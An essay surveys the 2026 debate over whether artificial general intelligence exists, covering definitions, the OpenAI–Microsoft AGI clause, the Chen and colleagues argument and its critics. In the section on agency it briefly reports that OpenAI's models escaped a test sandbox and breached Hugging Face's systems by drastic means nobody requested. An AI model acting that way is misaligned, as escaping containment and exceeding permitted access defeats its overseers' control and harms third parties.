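# Does artificial general intelligence already exist, or might it never exist?

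## What artificial general intelligence means and how the dispute arose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is a machine that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, such as planning a journey, learning a game or drafting a contract. Researchers have wanted to build such a machine since the 1950s, but in autumn 2026 they disagreed about whether anyone had done so.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-6 Astra model. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was giving a personal opinion, and OpenAI does not officially call Astra AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). *5 Ways AGI Could Unfold*, a web page by the research and advisory firm Gartner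 that predates Astra's release, says AGI is "currently hypothetical" and "doesn't even exist".

It is hard to tell whether this is a disagreement about a fact. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that Brockman named no definition or test when he made his claim. Gartner has a demanding definition, which covers all cognitive tasks and includes learning in physical environments. "Hypothetical" has at least three meanings, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

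### The basic terms

The opposite of AGI is narrow AI, a system competent at one kind of task, such as playing chess. A pocket calculator is narrow but does arithmetic better than any human. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that Google's search engine has beaten every individual human at recalling facts for at least a decade without anyone calling it AGI. The range of tasks a system can do is therefore separate from how well it does them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), gives the reverse example of the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate.

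A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. Engineers train it on very large amounts of text, and now often images, to predict what comes next, and then train it further to carry out requests. Astra is an LLM, and so is Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

LLMs are hard to classify as narrow or general because their basic training task is narrow but their uses are broad. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* classifies nearly all current AI as narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with the early language models. He argued that predicting the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and that a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of requests.

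Superintelligence is a higher standard than AGI because it requires a system to greatly exceed humans in almost all cognitive tasks. The researchers who championed AGI expected machines to reach the human level and then surpass it. One of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser that "The human level is an arbitrary point". People now often confuse the two ideas in ordinary talk, and Agüera y Arcas complains that many say AGI when they mean superintelligence.

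In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had used Claude to complete a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. Elon Musk took this as a sign that superintelligence had arrived, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. LeCun's objection is about breadth. Both AGI and superintelligence require ability across many fields, and a single proof, however hard, is evidence of ability in only one.

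The definition of AGI concerns what a machine can do and leaves open whether the machine is conscious. The phrase "strong AI" has been used in both senses. Gartner used it as another name for AGI when announcing its webinar *Hype vs Reality* (2025), whereas some academic writers reserve it for programs that would be conscious.

Much of the evidence about LLMs comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the model the tasks and manages its memory and tools during a test. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, for example, is meant to test reasoning in situations the model has not met before (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). According to the AGI Society, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9%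 with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

### From a research banner to a contract clause

The first AI researchers aimed at general intelligence and thought it was close. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that machines would do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. When such forecasts failed, funders lost patience, and most researchers moved to narrower problems, such as recognising speech or faces, where they could show results. Goertzel told Musser that by the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

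The term AGI dates from that period. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in a discussion of automated military production, and Goertzel and Shane Legg reintroduced it around 2002 for the research programme that most of the field had dropped. Pei Wang, who teaches a course on AGI at Temple University and helped to organise the first AGI conference in 2008, explained the added "general" to Fortune (2024) by saying, "We don't want to build tools. We want to build a thinking machine." AGI in this sense was a goal, and its vague definition did little harm because nobody was close enough to argue about whether they had reached it.

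OpenAI then wrote the aim into its mission. Its Charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This wording omits Wang's thinking machine and uses the labour market as the standard instead. In July 2019 OpenAI took an investment from Microsoft and agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". Under their arrangement, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI existed. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that a contract that depends on the arrival of AGI needs a more concrete definition than the Charter's to determine when it has arrived.

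According to a December 2024 report by the news site The Information, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in 2023 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is a very poor test of general intelligence, because a narrow product that sold well enough could pass it. Fletcher and Khan ask whether the AI would have to create the profit itself. They argue that if ordinary product income counts, reaching the threshold is only a matter of time.

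In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a cap. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause has ended.

The clause matters because it changed the incentives. Fletcher and Khan observe that a contractual threshold changes what each party wants to say about a system even when the system stays the same, and that it may reward delay, vagueness and shifting definitions. A lawsuit could create the opposite incentive. In his suit against OpenAI, Musk claimed that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI. If Willison is right, the Microsoft agreement gave Brockman no reason either to claim AGI or to avoid claiming it in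 September 2026. A formal declaration the previous November would have gone to a panel of experts, but he was speaking to reporters, and no Microsoft licence depended on his remark. OpenAI still had a commercial incentive, because it had a product to launch.

Greg Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He called AGI a "blurry thing" for which people have their own definitions.

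By then the word was widely used, and Musser reckons that it had steered trillions of dollars of investment. He writes that people in the field used to redraw the boundary after each advance, in chess, in Go and then in chatbots, so that machines still fell short of it, but the leading AI companies now try to erase it. He adds that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while today's systems still lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential.

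### Three meanings of "hypothetical"

Calling a machine hypothetical may mean only that nobody has built it. Project Orion, a design for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions, is hypothetical in this sense. Engineers think existing technology would be enough to build it, and the obstacles are political and environmental.

It may also mean that nobody knows whether the thing is possible. For example, no one has built a space elevator, a cable running from the ground into orbit, and no one knows whether it can be built. It would need a material that is both strong enough and light enough, and no one can yet make a cable from such a material.

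People may disagree about whether AGI exists because nobody has defined it clearly enough to recognize it. IBM notes that a formal definition of AGI first requires a formal definition of intelligence and agreement on how intelligence would show itself in a machine. The companies' definitions compare machines with "humans", which Fletcher and Khan point out could mean the best human at each task, an average one or one picked at random. A machine might match a randomly picked person but not the best one. The AGI Society says there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society (ACS) that the "general" in the name probably means there will never be a single test.

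People can hold these doubts separately. An engineer might count a machine as AGI if it can learn any office job as quickly as a new employee. She might be confident that someone can build one, because human brains are physical things and can already do this, but see that nobody has built one yet. She doubts only that AGI exists now. An opinion piece in Taipei Times (2025) argues that there is no such thing as AGI, yet takes seriously the prediction of software that throws many people out of work and makes major scientific breakthroughs. Someone with this view doubts the concept of AGI but can expect most of the same machines as the engineer.

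Each doubt must also be resolved differently. A working machine would show that AGI has been built and is therefore possible. An argument from mathematics or physics could show that AGI is impossible. Neither would help someone who thinks the term is undefined, since people would first have to agree on what it means. Gartner's phrase "currently hypothetical" suggests only that AGI has not been built. But the same Gartner page also includes the views of people who think AGI is impossible, and of others who think intelligence is so relative a concept that AGI "may already be here and we'll only know in retrospect".

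### The four views

Answers to the question of whether AGI exists fall into four groups.

- It exists: LLMs already do a wide enough range of cognitive tasks, and do them well enough, to deserve the name, as Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 and Brockman now believes.

- It does not exist yet: today's systems still lack abilities that general intelligence requires, though later ones may acquire them.

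- It cannot exist: intelligence depends on something no machine can have, such as a living body, or is too complex for anyone to build.

- The question has no definite answer: calling a machine intelligent is closer to calling an artwork beautiful than to measuring an engine's horsepower, a comparison from Gartner's *Artificial General Intelligence Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024).

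## The case that general AI already exists

The claim that general AI exists is older than Astra. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research wrote that one could reasonably see OpenAI's GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of AGI. That October, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the claim without that qualification in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the leading language models with ENIAC, an electronic computer from 1945. ENIAC had far less speed, memory and reliability than today's computers, but its users could already program it with loops and conditional instructions, which gave it a range of uses that its predecessors lacked. They argued that later AI will likewise improve on the models of 2023, but that those models had already achieved generality.

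In February 2026, *Nature* published a more developed argument, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. The four authors are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. The piece is an invited comment rather than a peer-reviewed research paper, and it relies on reasoning and on other people's test results.

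### The argument and its premises

Chen and colleagues informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to extracts in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, adds that they look for both breadth, meaning ability across fields such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance within those fields.

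The argument has four premises.

1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike mind or superintelligence.
3. We infer that other people have it from how they behave, talk and solve problems.
4. We should apply the same inference to LLMs, and their behaviour is good enough to support it.

Chen draws the conclusion that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

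Chen and colleagues assume that individual humans have general intelligence. They acknowledge that some people think nobody has it, but set that view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Their assumption makes the standard one person rather than humanity as a whole. No single person can do number theory, surgery and simultaneous translation, so a machine does not have to do all three either.

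General intelligence therefore does not require perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields. A machine also does not have to work like the human brain, which is only one kind of thinking system, or be superintelligent, since no human is.

Some readers thought this standard too low. One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on a philosophy blog, pointed out that LLMs have data, memory and energy that no human has, so we should expect more of them. He said the argument was like firing a shell from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. This is a fair complaint about efficiency, but the definition concerns which tasks a machine can do, not the resources it uses. A better complaint is that comparing what people and models can do today leaves out people's ability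 to learn new tasks. A lawyer who knows no surgery could have trained as a surgeon, and this capacity is a large part of what makes her intelligence general.

The case depends mainly on inferring intelligence from behaviour. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains what we observe better than its rivals do. When a new neighbour gives sensible answers about plumbing, tax and poetry, the best explanation is that she is intelligent. No single answer is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues write that with other people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding", and they ask people to treat machines in the same way.

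The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputed this step on both blogs. He imagined an enormous table that lists a good reply to anything a person could type. A machine that looked up its answers there would do as well as a human in any typed conversation, yet no one would call it intelligent. He also argued that the origin of an answer is evidence. Shoppers can tell at a glance that a fruit in a grocer's shop is real, but they would look more closely if they knew that many people had been making imitations. We know that engineers built LLMs to produce humanlike text, and in his view this weakens the inference from good answers to intelligence, which is sound for a person who has no phone to consult.

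Maudlin is right that background knowledge matters to the inference. But his table does not show that LLMs lack intelligence, because an LLM is far too small to store a reply to everything it can answer and has to compute its replies somehow. The table does show that anyone who defines AGI purely by the tasks a machine can do must either accept the table as AGI or add a condition about how the machine works. Tech Policy Press' *the illusion of agi or what language models can do without thought* takes the second course by treating intelligence as an inner state and fluent language as only an indicator of it.

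The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". The second term has its own history, and someone could accept that LLMs show a general kind of intelligence without accepting that they are AGI as OpenAI's Charter describes it.

### Three levels of evidence

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three levels of increasing difficulty.

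- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They think the leading LLMs have reached the Turing-test and expert levels. They do not require the superhuman level, because few humans reach it. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than LLMs provide.

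The Turing-test level is named after a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, both of which try to seem human, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the human. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran this game with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* comment.) Each participant played eight rounds. Interrogators saw both conversations side by side for up to five minutes and then said which partner was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

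Jones and Bergen tested three LLMs: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. They instructed all the LLMs to convince the interrogator that they were human, and told some versions of GPT-4.5 and LLaMa to play a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture and uses slang. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

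| System | Students | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators guessing at random would choose the machine as the human half the time. In both groups, they chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, and so more often than they chose the real human. Without the persona, it won only 36% of its games. Jones and Bergen do not think this undermines the result, since a developer could train a model to behave that way permanently. They also argue that the model could not have won through tricks such as slang alone, because it had to seem more human than the actual person in the other window.

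It is less clear how much this result shows about intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a partner was human. The persona instructions told the model that it did not have "expansive world knowledge" and should not pretend to, so the winning version of GPT-4.5 hid the breadth on which the case for general AI relies. Jones and Bergen call the game a test of humanlikeness and not a direct test of intelligence. The result is good evidence of adequate conversation over five minutes, which is all that the Turing-test level requires.

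The case for general intelligence therefore depends mainly on the expert level. The evidence at that level was already considerable by February 2026, when a version of Google's Gemini had performed at gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It has grown since. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. But most of this evidence comes from benchmarks, and Marcus and his co-authors reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence.

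Creative and practical reasoning is harder to score. A scholar writing about philosophers and poetry told Leiter Reports that ChatGPT could produce eerily competent short essays but never anticipated his insights. That would disqualify it from the superhuman level or a good university post, but not from the expert level, which requires only competence.

### Ten objections and the replies

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. The best known is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them and must therefore fail on truly new problems. The evidence so far is against the prediction that they will fail, because LLMs can now solve the new problems that Olympiad organisers set each year.

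Critics on Leiter Reports made the prediction more precise. They argued that LLMs can interpolate, or fill in between examples they have seen, but cannot extrapolate beyond them. One reader thought an LLM could write a Beatles song in the style of the composer Anton Webern but could not produce an original proof. Another replied that the distinction is hard to apply to LLMs because they represent text in spaces with so many dimensions that almost any new input lies outside the known examples, which makes almost everything they do extrapolation. A third thought that LLMs only interpolate but that humans mostly do the same, even in science.

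At that time, AI's results in mathematics were modest. Readers discussed a paper on AI solutions to some of Paul Erdős's open problems, whose authors thought the right expert could easily have solved any of them. The claims of November 2026 are much larger. Mathematicians were still checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reported on it. If the proof is correct and Claude supplied the main ideas, "recombining patterns" will be a poor description of what Claude did.

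New proofs will not settle the separate question of whether LLMs understand what they produce. Leon Bergen admits that researchers lack a detailed account of how the abilities of LLMs emerged. This counts against confident claims on either side, because nobody can show from an LLM's inner workings whether it understands mathematics or merely parrots.

#### World models

Critics also say that LLMs lack a world model, an internal representation of how the physical world works. Chen and colleagues reply that having one "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". By this standard, an LLM has at least a limited world model, because it can predict what would happen to ice cream left in the sun and what would happen if someone put it back in the freezer.

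Ali Hasan objected on Daily Nous that the reply conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, which it does not address. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book so good that his written answers convince Chinese speakers. The man could answer questions correctly, including ones about ice cream, without understanding any of his answers. Searle's argument is controversial, but the reply needs some response to it, because the reply defines a world model by the answers a system gives, while the critics were asking what produces those answers.

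That question is open to research. A contributor to Leiter Reports cited studies that look for world models inside LLMs, with evidence for and against them. Another described a simple test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked the LLMs then available to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew the possum well but misplaced the labels, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for example. A third contributor blamed the way developers had attached image software to language models and expected the fault to disappear within one to three years. If he is right, the errors resulted from how these systems were engineered in early 2026 and are little evidence about LLMs in general.

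#### Words without bodies

A related objection, that LLMs understand only words, is out of date because developers now also train the models on images and sound. Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, raised a version of the objection that training on more kinds of data may not resolve. Judges sometimes decide cases for reasons of policy or politics that they leave out of their written opinions. An LLM that learns from the opinions isn't exposed to those reasons, and legal scholars have found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. One reader replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since a brilliant foreigner who had read only the opinions would make the same mistake.

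Other critics think general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues answer that people would attribute intelligence to an alien who spoke to us only by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

Hawking is a poor example because he lost the use of his body only as an adult, after a childhood spent learning from it. Will Conner pointed out on Daily Nous that supporters of the objection think general intelligence requires a system to act on its surroundings and adapt to the feedback, not that bodies are special in themselves. Daniel Story found a deeper difficulty, which is that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when a critic mentions something humans do with their bodies, they call the requirement biased towards humans. They could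 answer that moving a body is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions. Both answers are reasonable, but someone who counts driving or nursing as largely cognitive work will not accept either.

#### Agency

The weakest reply concerns agency, the capacity to form and pursue goals. Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs do not set independent goals or start work unprompted. They argue that intelligence does not require autonomy and compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked.

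The comparison shows at most that something can be intelligent without goals of its own. It doesn't show that such a thing can have *general* intelligence, which Conner thinks plausibly includes forming new goals in response to new situations. As a reader of Leiter Reports explained, nobody has specified the task in an unfamiliar situation, so a system has to work out what is worth doing. If a person always does this for it, the generality belongs partly to the person. Chen and colleagues' definition makes this problem worse for them, because deciding what to do next is a cognitive task that humans perform all day.

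Other readers gave a better reply. LLMs that reason step by step already set themselves subgoals, drop the ones that fail and return to earlier ones. Researchers have also studied agents that invent their own goals. On this view, most commercial models wait for instructions because companies want predictable products, not because the technology requires it. Events since February give this view some support. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as Axios recalled when Astra came out. The models chose drastic means that nobody had asked for, but they were in a test that people had set up, so the incident is weaker evidence that they can choose their own ends.

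#### The remaining objections

The other five objections are that LLMs have no sense of self, learn inefficiently, hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact), fall short of economic expectations, and have an alien kind of intelligence.

Chen and colleagues note that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but a general intelligence must also handle unfamiliar tasks, and a system that needs vast amounts of data for each new skill will learn many of them too slowly to be useful. Elisa Freschi added on Daily Nous that an LLM needs billions of examples, so many more than an infant that the two probably learn in different ways.

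They reply to the objection about hallucination that humans also have false memories and cognitive biases, and often assert them with confidence. Another Daily Nous reader answered that a human professor can usually identify the limits of her knowledge, whereas an LLM's errors are unpredictable. This difference is one of degree, and it may be shrinking. Independent tests found fewer hallucinations in Astra than in its predecessor, though still many, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

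The replies on economics and alienness are stronger. Industry leaders may want perfect reliability or quick profits from a machine, but a person needs neither to count as intelligent. Humans are not less generally intelligent because they cannot control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, so a machine with an unusual mix of strengths may also be generally intelligent. On the objection about the self, one reader compared LLMs with people whose memory disorders keep them from recalling earlier conversations. Such people can still be generally intelligent.

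### What Brockman and Huang claimed

The company heads who declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived gave no comparable argument. At the briefing for Astra's launch, Brockman predicted that people would later date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He was more direct in his Stratechery interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

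Siegler took all this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best "an irrelevant marketing term".

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. In the same post he said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more were on the way (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such announcement of the year. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

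Brockman replied that the AGI era was beginning, whether people dated it to Astra, to the model before it or to the one after. That claim is very hard to check, because no result for any one of the three models could count against it. Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or test of AGI. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called Huang's post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Marcus offered his own ten-point definition and judged that Astra met one or two of the points.

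Huang sells the processors and Brockman sells the model, but their interests do not make them wrong. Their claims lack a definition of AGI, but one can try to supply it. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* uses OpenAI's Charter, which requires a system to be both broadly capable and highly autonomous, and finds that Astra has moved further towards autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. This is progress towards the Charter's standard, but less than Brockman claimed. Those who think AGI exists also disagree about this standard. Chen and colleagues say that intelligence does not require autonomy, so a machine like their Oracle of Delphi would meet their standard but not the Charter's.

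By late November the boldest claims were about superintelligence. Musk announced its arrival on 22 November but named no model and gave no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Altman told a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was now smarter than the best scientists in most cases, though it had not been at the start of the year. He gave no concrete evidence either, according to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*. On 1 December he said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, as Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported.

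Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave more of an argument. According to Raj, Wang thinks the Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem humans have devised, and that a system able to help prove it does not lack intelligence. He wrote that "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" still keep AI from greatly surpassing humans in every field. These are large exceptions, because most jobs consist of cognitive tasks that a person cannot do without the know-how of the field, however good she is at mathematics. Wang was describing the distance to superintelligence, but a model that lacks the know-how to do ordinary work also falls short of AGI.

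## The case that general AI is still hypothetical

The most detailed reply to Chen and colleagues came from the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. They published a short version in *Nature*, and Marcus posted a longer one on his blog in February 2026. They argue that nobody has built AGI yet, not that it is impossible.

*AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) summarises a tweet in which Capraro reduced the reply to three points: people who announce AGI have changed what the term means, they mistake high test scores for the ability to handle new situations, and they overlook that very different processes can produce the same answers.

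### What the term originally meant

According to Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, researchers introduced the term AGI for systems with robust and flexible competence. Such a system would keep working when conditions changed, apply what it had learned in one field to another, and cope with tasks nobody had prepared it for. The three writers cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter's measure adds up the reward an agent could expect in every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. A program that played chess brilliantly but did everything else badly would score low.

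The three accuse later writers of weakening this standard, some by equating AGI with economically useful work and others with good benchmark results. But Gubrud used the term in a military context before Legg and Goertzel did, so the practical reading is at least as old as the scientific one. Chen and colleagues did not define AGI by benchmarks, and their definition includes coping with unfamiliar cognitive tasks. The two sides disagree less about the standard than about what would show that a machine meets it.

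Quattrociocchi and his co-authors think success on familiar tasks is very weak evidence of general intelligence. They cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing, yet became unstable when conditions changed slightly. A model that names the right illness without the information a doctor would need must be relying on something else, perhaps a pattern in how examiners write questions.

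They are less persuasive about the Turing test. They point out that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed it by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges, but Chen and colleagues' case depends mainly on expert-level work.

### Pigeons and news sites

In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people from those without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus point out that this does not show abstraction or flexible reasoning outside the task. They conclude that similar behaviour can come from fundamentally different processes, and that an LLM's resemblance to a person gives "no insight" into whether it has judgement or can generalise reliably.

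Behaviour gives some insight into whether a system has general intelligence, so "no insight" is too strong. We deny that pigeons have general intelligence mainly because of everything else they cannot do. A pigeon that sorts photographs cannot describe the people in them or guess why they are standing in a queue. These failures are also behavioural evidence, from a wider range of tasks, and LLMs do far better than pigeons on those tasks.

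The three rely on *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi co-wrote, for evidence about LLMs themselves. The researchers gave six LLMs the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites against fixed criteria. The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, and two of the six labelled about a third of them unreliable.

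Loru and colleagues also gave some models only a site's web address. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 when it could see the homepage. The researchers suspect that the models draw largely on associations from their training data instead of assessing the content. People do something similar when they trust a famous newspaper without reading it.

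In a second experiment, 50 Italian adults with no training in fact-checking chose five of six criteria for judging a news site and ranked them. Each person then looked at six Italian-language sites, read up to two articles on each, and said whether the site was reliable. Software agents running on Gemini followed the same steps, and the researchers could compare the results for 27 sites. People and agents both ranked factual accuracy first. The agents put openness about ownership among their top three criteria, while people cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. The agents rejected 77% of the sites that people had judged reliable.

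People and LLMs used different criteria in the experiment, but this does not show that people judged better. The human participants' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's, while the LLM agents identified every unreliable site. The agents' attention to ownership is also closer to what professional fact-checkers do, as Loru and colleagues acknowledge.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe the results rather differently, writing that people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement when the evidence was mixed, while the models gave confident verdicts. The main article describes ratings from 1 to 5 and a yes-or-no verdict, but mentions no measure of confidence or option to withhold judgement, so it gives little support to this contrast. The models are also old by the standards of autumn 2026.

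### Whether the process matters

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Matjaž Perc, offers a general theory of these differences. It describes LLMs as systems that complete patterns rather than "epistemic agents", meaning beings that form and assess beliefs. Even if LLMs work very differently from people, it doesn't follow that they are not intelligent.

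Chen and colleagues' alien is a good test of that step. If an alien sent us sensible answers by radio for years, on everything from physics to family quarrels, we would call it intelligent without knowing how its mind worked, and we would expect its mind to work differently from ours. People already talk about LLMs this way. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quotes Terrence Sejnowski's remark that it was "as if a space alien suddenly appeared" and could communicate with us.

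Tim Maudlin thinks we would have a reason to trust the alien that we lack for LLMs. He wrote on Daily Nous that the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, whereas engineers built the LLM. Another reader asked whether a system that works unlike a human could ever count as intelligent on its performance alone. Maudlin said no, because his giant table of replies would perform just as well. But origins are only indirect evidence of intelligence. Learning that engineers on another planet had built the alien would raise a new question about it, but we would still have to explain its years of good answers.

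Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, gives another reason to treat people and LLMs differently. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do. But engineers designed LLMs to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and he thinks this mechanism is enough to explain their answers. Before accepting a machine as AGI, he would want evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

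No ordinary machine could provide that evidence, because its mechanism accounts for what it does, even when nobody can trace the steps. Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle, but his test seems to rule it out. Humans might also fail the test if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely. Yet a mathematician would still be intelligent even if a full account of her neurons explained how she found a proof.

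A better reason to care about process is that correct answers can come from something other than the ability being tested. In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, even when his trainer was away, and an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping. Mitchell told this story in a 2025 lecture, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, to argue that AI researchers should test for such alternative explanations.

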